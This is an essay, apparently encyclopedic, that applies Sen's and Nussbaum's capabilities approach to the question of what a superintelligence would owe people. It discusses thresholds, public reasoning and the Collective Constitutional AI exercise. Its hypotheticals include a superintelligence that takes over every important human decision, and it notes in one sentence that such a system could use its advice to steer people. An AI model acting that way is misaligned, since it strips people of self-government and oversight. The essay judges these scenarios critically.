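# The capabilities approach as a standard for what a superintelligence would owe people

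## What capabilities are, and the question a superintelligence raises

The capabilities approach is a framework in economics and political philosophy for judging how well people's lives are going. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen introduced it in 1979, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum later built a theory of justice on it. Both argue for judging a person's condition by what that person is really able to do and be. Income matters as a means to this, and happiness matters too, but neither reliably measures it. The approach has most influenced the study of poverty and development, where the usual question is what governments and institutions ought to do for the people who depend on them.

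The question also applies to a superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds humans in nearly every cognitive task. If one existed, had secured human survival, and largely determined the conditions in which people live, what more would it owe them?

Lack of resources would probably not be much of an excuse for a superintelligence to do little for people. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) states, in an appendix on what superintelligent systems might do to humans, that a sufficiently advanced system would need almost no resources to keep people happy or well. The appendix also lists as possibilities limits on human freedom, which it treats as a weaker version of slavery, and an offer to live in a virtual world that meets every bodily and mental need. People under such a system could be healthy, safe and cheerful and still have very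 little say in how they lived, and it is not obvious whether the system would then have done all it should.

Asking what a superintelligence owes people assumes that norms can influence its behavior, either because its developers trained it to follow them or because it responds to moral reasons. That assumption may be false, in which case people could still use a moral standard to describe how the system treats them, but the standard would not affect that treatment.

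### Sen's question in 1979

The approach began with a lecture at Stanford University, *Equality of What?* (Sen, 1979). Sen asked in what respect a society that cares about equality should make people equal, and he tested three existing answers on the case of a disabled person.

Utilitarians want the largest possible total of utility, meaning pleasure or satisfied desire. They would therefore divide a fixed income so that an extra unit of money adds the same amount of utility whoever receives it. Suppose a disabled person gets half as much utility from any given income as a neighbour, whom Sen calls a pleasure-wizard. At equal incomes, extra money adds more utility if it goes to the neighbour, so the neighbour gets the larger share. The disabled person, who already got less utility from the same income, now has less income too. If utility grows with the logarithm of income, for example, the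 disabled person gets a third of the money and the neighbour gets two thirds.

Equalising total utility reverses this, since anyone with less utility then has a claim to more income. But Sen points out that the disabled person may be as content as everybody else, either because of a sunny temperament or from having learned to expect little. The person would then have no claim to extra income, despite still being unable to get about. This is already a problem when a government measures utility. A superintelligence that understood human psychology well might be able to produce contentment directly, whatever people's circumstances, and anyone who measured only contentment would have to call the result a complete success.

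The third answer came from the philosopher John Rawls, who compared people by their shares of "primary goods": rights, opportunities, income, wealth and the social bases of self-respect. By this measure, a disabled person with an ordinary share has no special claim. Rawls defended leaving out hard cases like this by saying that they can distract our moral perception because they arouse pity and anxiety. Sen replied that hard cases exist and that the problem extends beyond them, since health, climate, working conditions and body size all affect what a person needs. He argued that Rawls had looked at goods and neglected "what these good things do to human beings".

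Sen proposed to look instead at basic capabilities, such as being able to move about, meet one's nutritional needs, have clothing and shelter, and take part in the life of the community. He offered this only as a partial guide to the part of morality that concerns equality, and he expected the relative weights of different capabilities to vary from one society to another. Anyone who applies the proposal to a superintelligence starts with an idea of what to compare but must still work out most of the standard.

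### Functionings, capabilities and a fast

The capabilities approach distinguishes functionings from capabilities. A functioning is something a person does or is, such as taking part in politics or being well fed. A capability is the real opportunity to achieve a functioning if one chooses to. Basu and López-Calva (2002), in *Functionings and Capabilities*, use the example of a bicycle to separate functionings from goods. The bicycle is a good, and getting to work quickly is a functioning. Two people may own identical bicycles while only one can ride far. The pleasure of the ride is separate from both the good and the functioning, and may or may not follow.

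The word "real" in the definition of capability excludes opportunities that exist only on paper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) describes a woman who has every legal right to vote but has no means of getting to the nearest polling station, 200 kilometres away. Another woman may live next door to a polling station, but in a country where women who vote risk violence. Neither has the capability to vote. A third woman who could easily vote but stays at home has the capability without the functioning.

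Functionings are easier to observe than capabilities, but they don't show what else a person could have done. Sen (2005), in *Human Rights and Capabilities*, illustrates this by comparing Mahatma Gandhi, who fasted in protest against British rule in India, with the victim of a famine. Neither was well nourished, but Gandhi could have eaten and the famine victim could not. An account of their lives that left this out would be strange. Basu and López-Calva make a related point with a person who stays in Poland and does not go to Florida. To judge that person's situation, we need to know whether they chose not to go or lacked the money or a visa. Ideally, we would know both what the person could have done and what they did.

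The political theorist Susan Okin objected that Sen stretches the word "freedom" to cover everything of central value in human life, including good health and nourishment. Sen replied that being well nourished is a functioning, not a freedom. The freedom, he said, is the ability to be well nourished, which a person may choose not to use, as Gandhi did when he fasted.

The same distinction applies to the virtual world. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* presents entering it as a free and reversible choice. Someone who enters on those terms and someone whom the system puts there permanently may have identical experiences and be equally happy. By the capabilities standard, the first person is still better off, even if she never leaves, because she can leave and live some other way.

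### From goods to a capability set

Sen gave the idea a formal structure in his 1985 book *Commodities and Capabilities*. In the version that Basu and López-Calva present, it starts from a bundle of goods, *x*. Goods have characteristics, which the function *c* picks out, so that *c*(*x*) is the list of useful properties in the bundle: rice has nutrition, a bicycle has transport. These properties are the same whoever owns the goods. What differs from person to person is the conversion function *f* (Sen's own name for it is "utilization function"), which turns characteristics into functionings. The result is a list of functionings, *b*:

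*b* = *f*(*c*(*x*))

A person can usually put the same goods to more than one use, so there is a set *F* of conversion functions open to that person. There is also a set *X* of bundles that the person can obtain. The capability set *Q* collects every *b* that the person could reach by choosing some bundle and some way of using it:

*Q* = { *b* : *b* = *f*(*c*(*x*)) for some *f* in *F* and some *x* in *X* }

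Each member of *Q* is a whole combination of functionings. Saith (2001), in *Capabilities*, imagines a person who owns a sack of rice and a bicycle. Because cycling uses energy, the person can be either moderately nourished and mobile or well nourished and stationary, and these two combinations make up the capability set. Someone who checked separately whether the person could be well nourished and whether the person could get around would answer yes to both questions and miss that the person cannot do both at once.

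A conversion factor is anything that determines how much a person can do with a given resource. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (Ratti and Graves, 2025) distinguishes personal factors, such as metabolism or reading skills, from social ones, such as gender roles and hierarchies, and environmental ones, such as climate and location. A bicycle expands its owner's capabilities a good deal in the Netherlands, which has cycle paths, but hardly at all in a desert. Sen adds a person's position relative to others. For example, the clothes a person needs to appear in public without shame depend on what everyone else is wearing. An AI tool could similarly lose value once all the neighbours have a better one.

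In an invented case, Irena and Dara each receive the same AI assistant, which communicates only in writing. Both women live near a clinic, and neither has any other source of advice. The assistant's relevant characteristics are medical guidance and legal guidance. The two functionings considered are getting an illness treated in time and arguing a land claim before the local council. A pair of numbers, with the illness first, represents what each woman achieves. A 1 means she achieves the functioning, and a 0 means she does not.

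Irena reads well, and in her town any adult may address the council. She can use the assistant for both purposes, either one, or neither, so her capability set is {(1,1), (1,0), (0,1), (0,0)}. Dara never learned to read, and custom where she lives forbids women to speak before the council, so her capability set is {(0,0)}. The goods and their characteristics are the same for both women, so the sets differ only because *F* differs. As in the Gandhi comparison, Irena will end up with the same functionings as Dara if she never switches the assistant on.

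If the assistant has a voice, Dara can get medical guidance by listening, and her set grows to {(1,0), (0,0)}. She still can't achieve the second functioning, because however good the legal advice she hears, she isn't allowed to speak. To open that option, someone would have to change the custom, by persuading Dara's neighbours or by overruling them. This is a different sort of act from handing out a better device, because it changes how other people live.

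Sen's model was not made with a superintelligence in mind, but its implication for one is fairly direct. An aid agency that delivers bicycles can often say, truthfully, that it has no control over the state of the roads. A superintelligence with decisive power over living conditions could influence the goods, their design and most of the conversion factors (the conditions, such as roads, that affect what people can do with the goods). It therefore could not fulfil a duty concerning capabilities by distributing things and pointing to the obstacles that remained. But a duty to remove every obstacle would permit it to rearrange a great deal of human society, and few people would want a formula alone to justify that.

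The notation also does not settle how to compare capability sets. Irena's set ranks above Dara's because it contains everything in Dara's and more, but often neither set contains the other. Counting options does not help. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen’s Capability Approach* observes that a tenth brand of washing powder adds an option but almost no value, while the end of malaria in a region improves people's capabilities without giving them an extra option to choose. Comparing such sets therefore requires someone to judge which functionings matter and how much.

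### From a measure to a minimum

Sen leaves the judgement of which capabilities matter to public reasoning among the people concerned. Nussbaum drew up her own list of ten central capabilities and turned the approach from a way of comparing lives into a theory of minimum justice. In her theory, a government must secure each capability for every citizen up to a threshold, the lowest level that justice allows. This change matters here because we can judge that Irena is better off than Dara without implying that anyone has wronged Dara, but if justice requires a minimum and Dara is below it, she has a complaint.

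The question about superintelligence then has three kinds of answer. The capabilities answer is that the system should make sure each person has real opportunities to do and be the things that matter most, and leave people to choose among them. The perfectionist answer is that it should promote objectively good or excellent lives. The neutralist answer is that it should not act on any particular conception of the good life, and should confine itself to things like resources, rights and the satisfaction of people's own preferences.

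Most work that applies the capabilities approach to AI concerns present systems. Ratti and Graves use the approach to audit medical tools. In *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, Ratti (2025) uses it as a running example to sort out the field of AI ethics, which mainly studies machine-learning systems, such as those processing mortgage applications. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) models when an AI system really benefits a person, and treats a basic set of capabilities as an entitlement. The United Nations Development Programme, which has long used the approach to assess countries, devoted its *Human Development Report 2025* to AI and centred it on people's choices. None of these works is about an agent that controls the conditions of everyone's life.

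Two recent papers come somewhat closer. *Positive Alignment* (2026) is about aligning AI with human flourishing, and it cites Sen to support the view that human well-being is neither fixed nor universal. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) is about an economy after artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most human cognitive work. It defines economic value as the difference a system or institution makes to the lasting capabilities of persons and communities to flourish, and it counts exit and the capacity to revise one's ends as part of that value. It also denies that gains can automatically make up for violations of fundamental rights. An economist could use this definition to decide what to measure, but a superintelligence would also need to know how much of this value each person can claim.

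## Nussbaum's list as a minimum that is owed

Nussbaum's theory of justice gives every person the same claim: enough of each of ten capabilities to live a life worthy of human dignity. Nussbaum (2011), in *Creating Capabilities*, addresses the claim to governments. The list would also make a good first draft of what a superintelligence owes, because anyone can go through it item by item and check. In shortened form, the ten central capabilities are:

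1. Life: being able to live a human life of normal length.
2. Bodily health: being able to have good health, including reproductive health, with adequate food and shelter.
3. Bodily integrity: being able to move about freely and safe from assault, with opportunities for sexual satisfaction and a choice about having children.
4. Senses, imagination and thought: being able to use an educated mind, to enjoy and make works of one's own choosing, and to speak and worship freely.
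5. Emotions: being able to love, grieve, and feel gratitude or justified anger, without fear stunting one's emotional growth.
6. Practical reason: being able to form a view of what is good and to think critically about the plan of one's own life.
7. Affiliation: being able to live with other people and care about them, and to have the standing of someone whose worth equals theirs.
8. Other species: being able to live in relation to animals, plants and the natural world.
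9. Play: being able to laugh, play and enjoy recreation.
10. Control over one's environment: being able to take an effective part in political choices, to own property, and to seek work on equal terms with others.

Nussbaum chose these items by arguing about what a dignified life needs, and every item is open to challenge. She did not derive them from human nature, because people are born with a capacity for cruelty that a good upbringing should discourage. Some abilities are also harmless but too trivial to include, such as whistling "Yankee Doodle Dandy" while standing on one's head. If someone doubted that play belongs on the list, Nussbaum would point to the many women who do a day's paid work and then all the housework, and whose health, friendships and political life suffer for it. She would add that play is part of what makes life worthwhile.

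Nussbaum judges her list by the quality of the arguments for it, not by how many people accept them, because bad conditions can distort what people want. This is an advantage when the duty falls on a superintelligence, which might meet a standard based on wants or contentment by altering people's minds.

### Abilities and the conditions for using them

Nussbaum distinguishes three kinds of capability. Basic capabilities are the innate faculties that make later learning possible. Internal capabilities are developed traits and skills, such as physical fitness, self-confidence or a trained ability to argue in public. Combined capabilities are internal capabilities together with the political, social and economic conditions in which a person can use them. Justice requires combined capabilities, which correspond to what Sen calls capabilities.

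A society can stop people from using their abilities or fail to help them develop those abilities. Many countries teach people to think about politics and then censor them. Nussbaum writes that some Indian states welcome anyone who wants to take part in politics but do a terrible job of providing the schooling and health care poor people need to do so. Dara, in the invented case above, faced both obstacles, since she had never learned to read and custom kept her from speaking before the council.

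Nussbaum sets the same target for everyone, whatever their innate talent, so those who need more help to reach it should get more. If a cognitive disability prevents someone from choosing a candidate, Nussbaum would have a surrogate vote on that person's behalf. The entitlement covers anyone who has human parents and is capable of some active striving, which excludes only cases such as a permanent vegetative state.

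In Nussbaum's theory, entitlements do not rise with intelligence, so humans' claim on a superintelligence would not be weaker because it is far cleverer than they are. Their relative weakness is, if anything, a reason to help them more. They also don't need to offer anything in return, because Nussbaum rejects the social contract tradition's idea of justice as a bargain for mutual advantage.

### Dignity, the threshold and the ban on trade-offs

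Nussbaum admits that dignity is a vague notion, and she doesn't treat it as a self-evident foundation but gives it content through its links to respect, equality and agency. A concern for dignity still leads to different policies from a concern for satisfaction. Many children with severe cognitive disabilities might be perfectly content without an education. The court cases that opened public schools to them relied at crucial points on dignity, on the reasoning that leaving a child's mind undeveloped treats her as less than she is, even if she is happy.

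The threshold is the level of each capability that a life worthy of human dignity requires. Nussbaum wants it to be ample, "aspirational but not utopian", and leaves each nation to set the precise level through its constitution, courts and legislature. Some capabilities must be equal for everyone. Giving women half as many votes as men would insult them, however much those votes could achieve. But decent housing may be adequate even if some people have better.

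Each capability has its own threshold. A government cannot make up for a shortfall in one by supplying more of another or by handing out money, because the capabilities differ in kind and have no common unit. If a state violates its citizens' religious freedom, they have a complaint against it even when they are well fed and secure in every other way.

Sometimes a government can't bring people up to two thresholds at once. Nussbaum calls such a choice tragic because every option wrongs someone, even when one is clearly better. Poor parents in parts of India kept their children out of school because the family needed the children's wages. The state of Kerala removed the dilemma with flexible school hours and a midday meal that more than made up for the lost wages, and it nearly eliminated illiteracy. Nussbaum concludes that people who face a tragic choice should look for a way to abolish it.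 A superintelligence would have far more ways to do so than Kerala did, and could rarely claim that it lacked the resources.

Two of the ten capabilities, practical reason and affiliation, organise the rest. Practical reason has this role because planning one's life means choosing and ordering the activities that the other capabilities make possible. Affiliation has it because people exercise most of the others as social beings. For example, a job involves relationships with colleagues, and good health care protects a patient's privacy. Both also affect whether the other capabilities take an acceptable form. People who are well nourished but have no power to plan their own health and diet are, Nussbaum writes, "being taken care of the way we take care of infants".

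### Healthy, safe and idle

Suppose a superintelligence keeps everyone healthy, prevents violence and supplies endless entertainment. It also makes every important decision, including what the laws are, where people live, who does whatever work remains, and who has children and when. People choose their own meals, games and friends, and may say what they like. If a land dispute involves Irena, the system resolves it fairly before she hears of it. This arrangement is a success if it is measured by survival and comfort.

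Life and play, two of the capabilities on Nussbaum's list, qualify as part of the minimum a superintelligence would owe people. Bodily health also qualifies, provided that people may refuse treatment. Nussbaum sees a "huge moral difference" between a policy that promotes health and one that promotes the capability for health, because only the second respects someone who would rather live unhealthily.

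The system does not provide practical reason, by which Nussbaum means an opportunity to plan one's own life. Its residents can plan little more than an afternoon, even if they can form views about the good life and reflect on them for as long as they please. The system also fails to provide the political part of the tenth item, since residents take no part in the choices that govern them, and the right to seek work, since it assigns all work. It provides bodily integrity only in part. Residents are safer from assault than citizens have been under any government, but they have no say over where they live or whether they have children.

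The description leaves unclear whether people would have the other capabilities on the list. Using the senses, imagination and thought requires an adequate education, and a system that makes all the decisions has little practical reason to teach people how to make them. The emotions item depends on whether people stay strongly attached to one another once they no longer need each other's help. Living with other species depends on how much of the natural world the system has left within reach, and the rest of the tenth item depends on whether the system lets people own property.

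Affiliation is the hardest item to judge. The residents have friends, and no resident ranks below another. But affiliation also includes being treated as equal in worth to others, and Nussbaum had human others in mind. Her wording doesn't settle whether people are humiliated when all of them are subordinate to a machine.

The failure of practical reason also lowers the value of some of the passes, since the residents are healthy in the way well-tended infants are. Because of the ban on trade-offs, longer lives and better games would not compensate them. Their losses would probably grow over time, since Nussbaum observes that people usually acquire an internal capability by exercising it in some way and may lose it when they have no opportunity to use it. The first generation under the system would remember how to run a council or choose a career. Their grandchildren might not, and to restore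 the capability the system would then have to teach people before handing back the decisions. Nussbaum compares blocking a developed ability to imprisonment, and thinks that stunting an ability's development does deeper harm.

The main verdict would reverse if the system made only the decisions people chose to leave to it and returned them on request. A resident who left it every decision would then still have the capability for practical reason, as long as she kept the skill to use it. Her choice would be like Gandhi's when he fasted, since he could have eaten.

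Nussbaum also adopts Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit's idea of capability security, which is that people should be able to count on keeping their capabilities. Her example is Vasanti, an Indian woman who lived on a loan from her brothers. The loan gave her real options, but her brothers could call it in or turn her out of the house at any time. A later loan from a women's organisation made those options secure, because she could keep it as long as she made the payments. The residents' health and safety are like the brothers' loan, because they last only while the system continues to provide them. Making everyone feel secure would not solve this, since Nussbaum says that a government has not provided security if it has merely "bewitched" people into believing they have it.

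### Whether dignity can fix the threshold

These verdicts assume that dignity requires a threshold level of each capability. *Human dignity in the capability approach* (Claassen, 2015) criticises Nussbaum's attempt to ground the approach in dignity. *In Defense of Human Dignity in the Capabilities Approach* (Track, 2025) sides with Nussbaum and reports the central charge against her, that dignity cannot justify the threshold. Dignity has to rest on some feature of the being that has it. If that feature is the capacity to reason, the argument is circular, because practical reason is on the list as something dignity requires, and dignity itself rests on reason.

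Claassen also points out that early versions of the list did not mention dignity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry supports this, noting that Nussbaum first defended the list with an Aristotelian account of the truly human life and later as one that people with different ideas of the good could all endorse, while the items hardly changed. Nussbaum probably didn't use dignity to choose the items, since they were on the list before she appealed to it. Claassen gives dignity a smaller role, as a reason to respect the capabilities once some other argument has picked them out.

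Track replies that dignity, in Nussbaum's later work, rests on active striving. Nussbaum refuses to make reason a requirement for dignity because that would exclude some people with cognitive disabilities. Track adds that Claassen relies too much on Nussbaum's early writings on Aristotle, and that in her mature theory dignity, agency, equality and respect together support the list.

This removes the circularity but does not establish where the threshold lies. People's striving is a reason to give them room to strive, but it does not determine how many years of schooling they need or how much say over the local water supply. Other critics have similar doubts. Formosa and Mackenzie consider Nussbaum's conception of dignity under-theorised, and *Capability without dignity?* (2020) raises the possibility that it does the approach more harm than good.

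Nussbaum would let each nation's political process set the minimum level of each capability, which is reasonable for a state that answers to its citizens. She concedes that the world as a whole is a problem, because it has no overarching government that is accountable to everyone and could specify the capabilities. A superintelligence could specify them without being accountable to anyone, and it would then be deciding the extent of its own duty.

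The objection weakens the verdict on the idle residents much less. They have no say in public decisions, which puts them below the threshold wherever it lies. Their situation fails Nussbaum's list because the list requires that people be able to participate "effectively". It would still satisfy her rule that political liberties must be equal, since none of the residents has any political power. Claassen's later theory would probably give the same result. Liberal Currents' *The Capabilities Approach and the Problem of Perfectionism* describes that theory as centred on a single capability, "navigational agency", which is roughly the ability to find one's own way among the practices of a society. The residents have very little of that either. The idea of dignity does not settle closer cases, such as a system that let people decide a tenth of public questions and decided the rest itself.

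### A minimum for an agent with vast means

Critics have often complained that the threshold demands too much. In *Nussbaum: A Utilitarian Critique*, Stein objects that the theory would require spending enormous sums on people who gain very little from being moved towards the threshold. This objection is strong when the same money could do far more good for somebody else, but much weaker when an agent has enough resources to help both.

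The opposite worry arises when the system has vast means. Imagine that it reforms and brings everyone above all ten thresholds. People govern themselves, get a good education and live in good health to about eighty-five. The system could add another century of healthy life with trivial effort, but does not. Nobody falls short, since the first item on the list is a life of *normal* length. Yet it seems odd to conclude that the system owes people nothing more.

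Sufficientarianism is the view that justice is about everyone having enough. In a 2007 review of the literature, Paula Casal distinguished its positive thesis, that it is especially important to bring people above some threshold, from its negative thesis, that inequalities above the threshold do not matter. Richard Arneson argued in 2000 that Nussbaum's version of the capabilities approach is sufficientarian because it puts getting everyone to a "good enough" level ahead of all other concerns.

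Casal also raised a dilemma about where to set the threshold, which Nielsen and Axelsen set out in *Capabilitarian Sufficiency*. If the threshold is low, it is obvious why people must reach it, but implausible that the gap between the super-rich and those with barely enough is not a matter of justice. If it is high, indifference to what happens above it is easier to accept, but it is no longer clear why getting everyone there is so urgent.

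Nussbaum can fairly answer that she never accepted the negative thesis. She calls her theory partial and says that justice may well require more than the minimum. Drydyk (2021), in *Healthy enough?*, shows how much her view differs from that of Frankfurt, the philosopher who introduced sufficientarianism and held that inequality has no moral importance once everyone has enough. Nussbaum regards her threshold as compatible even with complete equality, and she thinks that only equality is adequate for political liberty. *Why not More Equality?* distinguishes being agnostic about inequalities above the threshold from being indifferent to them, and Nussbaum is agnostic. Her theory therefore gives no reason either to excuse or to condemn the system for withholding the extra century.

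A defender of the list could raise the threshold instead. Nussbaum wants a level that challenges nations to do better, and whether a level is utopian depends on what is possible. No country yet meets her standard, though she has suggested that Finland may be close. If the standard is applied to a superintelligence, a normal human lifespan might come to mean two hundred years. But this reply strengthens Claassen's objection. If the threshold rises with the means available, dignity alone does not fix it, and a life of eighty-five healthy years could be worthy of human dignity now but not later. Nussbaum leaves open whether rich and poor nations should have the same threshold.

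Nielsen and Axelsen keep the negative thesis but argue that what counts as enough differs between kinds of capability. Some goods are positional, meaning their value to one person depends on how much others have. Inequality above the threshold can therefore push people below it. If the system gave the extra century of life only to some, they might build up so much property and influence that everybody else lost an effective political voice. Nielsen and Axelsen's view implies that this outcome would be wrong, but that withholding the extra years from everyone would not be.

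Liam Shields replaces the negative thesis with a "shift thesis", which says that the reasons to benefit people change once they have enough, typically becoming weaker, but do not disappear. This seems to be the best repair. A government with a limited budget must usually put urgent reasons ahead of weak ones, but an agent that can add a century of healthy life while giving up almost nothing else needs only a weak reason to do it. To act on such reasons, though, the agent would need some idea of what is good for people beyond the minimum. Nussbaum deliberately doesn't supply one, because she thinks political principles should not rest on a full account of the good life.

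## Sen's alternative: a standard set by public reasoning

Nussbaum specifies what the minimum contains but leaves open what people should get above it. Sen does not specify even the minimum, and leaves its contents to open argument among the people concerned. A superintelligence that followed Sen would therefore have to obtain a list before it could apply one.

### Why Sen will not fix a list

In a footnote to *Elements of a Theory of Human Rights* (2004), Sen gives two reasons for not joining Nussbaum's search for a list. He doesn't see how anyone could choose the exact items and weights without knowing what the list is for, and he doesn't want theory to take over questions that belong to public reasoning. In *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason* (2004), he warns against building a "mausoleum" for a fixed and final list.

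Sen argues this at greater length in *Human Rights and Capabilities*, where he writes that leaving a capability off a final list gives it a weight of zero for every purpose, whatever the social conditions. When India became independent in 1947, it was reasonable to concentrate on elementary education and basic health, and not to worry much about whether everyone could communicate across the country. The internet later made such communication an important capability, which a list fixed in 1947 would have missed. People also come to understand capabilities better. Feminist economists, for example, drew attention to freedom from fixed family roles, which earlier writers had barely recognised. The weights change too, since food matters most when people are starving, and shelter may matter more once they are well fed but exposed to the weather.

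Sen holds that a freedom can be the subject of a human right only if it is important enough and other people can do something about it. Freedom from assault meets both conditions. Freedom from regular calls by neighbours one detests is not important enough. Tranquillity may matter enormously to a person, but Sen excludes it because others can do so little to provide it. A superintelligence might be able to do much more, in which case tranquillity could qualify as the subject of a human right.

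Sen does not object to a list made for a particular purpose. In 1989 the economist Mahbub ul Haq asked him to help design the Human Development Index, which the UNDP uses to compare countries on health, education and income. Sen describes its list as very minimal, chosen so that available statistics could show what national income leaves out. The UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025* applies the wider approach to AI. It argues that people's choices will determine whether AI expands what they can do, and it recommends an economy in which AI complements workers, deliberate steering of innovation, and investment in people's capabilities. All of this assumes that people still make the choices. The index does not measure whether they do, so the healthy, idle residents imagined above could rank near the top without any political voice, as long as the system kept them in school.

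### Nussbaum's reply

Nussbaum (2003), in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, argues that Sen needs a list because a society cannot promote freedom in general. It has to decide which freedoms to protect, and that decision amounts to a list. Freedoms conflict: a firm's freedom to pollute limits other people's freedom to enjoy a clean environment. Some are trivial, such as riding a motorcycle without a helmet, and some are unjust by definition, such as a husband's freedom to rape his wife without punishment. At a public discussion in Bielefeld in 2001, Sen answered that freedom is always good in itself but can be badly used, just as men can use their strength to beat women. Nussbaum finds this absurd for a freedom like the employer's freedom to discriminate by race, because there is no innocent way to use it.

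How strongly people want something does not determine whether they are entitled to it either. Nussbaum observes that a motorcyclist might pay a lot to ride without a helmet, while many citizens would pay little for the right to vote. She still regards the vote as an entitlement and riding without a helmet as a minor matter.

Nussbaum leaves the details of her list to each country, but she thinks a philosophical argument can justify the same list for all of them before most people accept it, just as Gandhi's and Martin Luther King's claims were justified before most people accepted them. She treats the list as open to revision. Sen calls it extremely useful for defining minimal rights against deprivation, and he expects some basic capabilities to appear on every list. They still disagree about whether a good argument can settle the list's content before the public has discussed it.

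Nussbaum seems right about at least part of the list, because public reasoning itself depends on certain capabilities. Sen wants claims to survive unobstructed, well-informed discussion. People who cannot read, speak freely or meet one another cannot have that discussion, so education, free speech and some form of political participation have to be in place before it starts. A system that followed Sen would have to secure these even if nobody had yet asked for them. The idle residents' lack of political power is therefore probably as clearly wrong on Sen's view as on Nussbaum's.

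Sen's worry about permanence is more serious for a superintelligence than for a state. Voters can remove a government that has adopted a bad list, and a legislature can amend the list, but a superintelligence could enforce it for centuries. Nussbaum's list is revisable, but that helps only if someone other than the system can revise it.

### Ranking options without agreed weights

Public reasoning can be useful even when it does not end in agreement. Sen expects it to settle some disputes and leave others open, and he thinks one person's considered judgement can be incomplete in the same way. The result is a partial ranking, which orders some pairs of options and leaves others unranked.

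Suppose a superintelligence could run a country's public services under three policies, which people score out of ten for health and for political control. Under policy A the system makes nearly all the decisions, and the scores are 9 for health and 3 for control. Under B, elected councils decide with the system's advice, and the scores are 7 and 6. Policy C has the same councils with poorer advice, and scores 6 and 5. If *w* is the weight on health and 1 − *w* the weight on political control, the totals are:

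A: 9*w* + 3(1 − *w*) = 3 + 6*w*

B: 7*w* + 6(1 − *w*) = 6 + *w*

C: 6*w* + 5(1 − *w*) = 5 + *w*

After a long debate people still disagree about *w*, but nobody defends a weight below 0.4 or above 0.7.

| Weight on health | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.4 | 6.4 | 5.4 |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| 0.6 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 5.6 |
| 0.7 | 7.2 | 6.7 | 5.7 |

B beats C by one point at every weight. People could have seen this without debating the weights, since B is better for both health and control. The debate does help them compare A and C. A is better for health and C for control, so the scores alone don't rank them, but A comes out ahead at every weight people accept except 0.4, where the two tie. A beats B only if *w* is above 0.6. Some people accept higher weights and others lower ones, so A and B remain unranked.

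Someone who had to act at once could defend choosing A or B, but not C. The system could choose B by using the midpoint of the range, 0.55, but nobody argued for the midpoint, and using it would settle the disagreement by arithmetic. Sen wants people to discuss such valuations openly and objects to hiding them in a mechanical convention.

If justice set a threshold of 4 for political control, A would be unacceptable however healthy it made people, and B would win. Under the partial ranking, a public that cared enough about health could still choose A. This is a weakness when the choice is hard to undo, because A gives people the least power to reverse it later. Sen could reply that the weights should reflect this, or that the ability to reopen a decision is part of public reasoning, so it shouldn't be traded against other goods. The second reply is stronger, but it amounts to accepting a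 minimum level of political control.

### If the superintelligence reasons better than the public

If a superintelligence could predict exactly what people would conclude after a year of informed debate, they might still need to hold the debate, depending on what public reasoning is for.

Public reasoning may be a method of finding the right list of capabilities. Debate brings in information and exposes mistakes, and a much better reasoner could do the same work faster. Some of what Sen writes fits this view. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Rights* he asks whether a claim would survive open discussion, so he can defend human rights even in countries whose governments forbid that discussion. A system could in principle run that test without consulting anybody. Sen also follows Adam Smith in wanting people to examine their own customs from "a certain distance", as outsiders might see them.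 A superintelligence might represent the outsiders' views better than any assembly could.

But public reasoning may also have authority because the people affected take part in it. Sen objects that theorists who fix a list of capabilities disregard what citizens "come to understand and value" and deny the reach of democracy. He adds that capabilities alone are not enough to judge whether a process is fair. In *Sen and Deliberative Democracy*, Crocker (2006) likewise reads Sen as judging social arrangements by how far they promote people's agency, and not only by the good or bad things that happen to them. On this view, just as a perfect election forecast does not put anyone in office, the system's prediction cannot replace the debate.

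Sen can hold both views because nobody in his examples reasons so much better than everyone else. With a superintelligence, the two views lead to different conclusions, and the second looks more plausible, at least for the weights. Some of the disagreement between 0.4 and 0.7 might come from ignorance. People who learned how much illness policy A would prevent might move towards a higher weight on health, and a superintelligence could help them see it. But others might know all the facts and still care more about governing themselves. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) makes a similar point about present models: in mathematics, intelligence can often replace detailed rules, but it does not determine which ethical trade-offs to make.

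A moral realist, who believes in moral facts independent of what anyone thinks, could answer that there is a correct weight and that the system might discover it. Even so, imposing that weight would reduce people's political control, which is one of the two things they are weighing. The system would do better to tell people what it had found and why, and let them decide. This depends on the advice being honest, since the system could also use it to steer people.

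### Asking the public how an AI should behave

AI developers have tried small versions of this. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes an exercise by the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. The paper cites the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that aligning AI with human values means identifying principles that people widely regard as fair, rather than finding the true moral theory. The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, and screened out anyone unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants voted on rules for a chatbot and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicate, hateful, irrelevant or unintelligible statements, leaving 275.

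Software then sorted the participants into two groups with different patterns of opinion. To score a statement, the researchers estimated the probability that a random member of each group would agree with it, and multiplied the two probabilities. A statement that 95% of one group and 90% of the other supported would score about 0.86. If support in the second group were 40%, the score would fall to 0.38, so a large group could not simply outvote a small one. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as were in the constitution that Anthropic's staff had written to train its Claude models. The cut-off score was about 0.72.

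Anthropic's own account of the exercise, *Collective Constitutional AI*, reports that the two constitutions shared roughly half their concepts and values. The public one put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. It left out a statement that AI should put the common good above individual rights, and the opposite statement that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare, because the groups disagreed about them. As in a partial ranking, the method kept what people agreed on. But a model still has to respond when the two values conflict, and without either statement, its response depends on the rest of its training.

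Huang and colleagues trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. The models performed equally well on language and math tests, and users found them equally helpful and harmless. The model with the public constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested, particularly disability and physical appearance. The researchers didn't directly measure how closely either model followed its principles, so their results are stronger evidence that public input can change a model than that the model does what the public asked.

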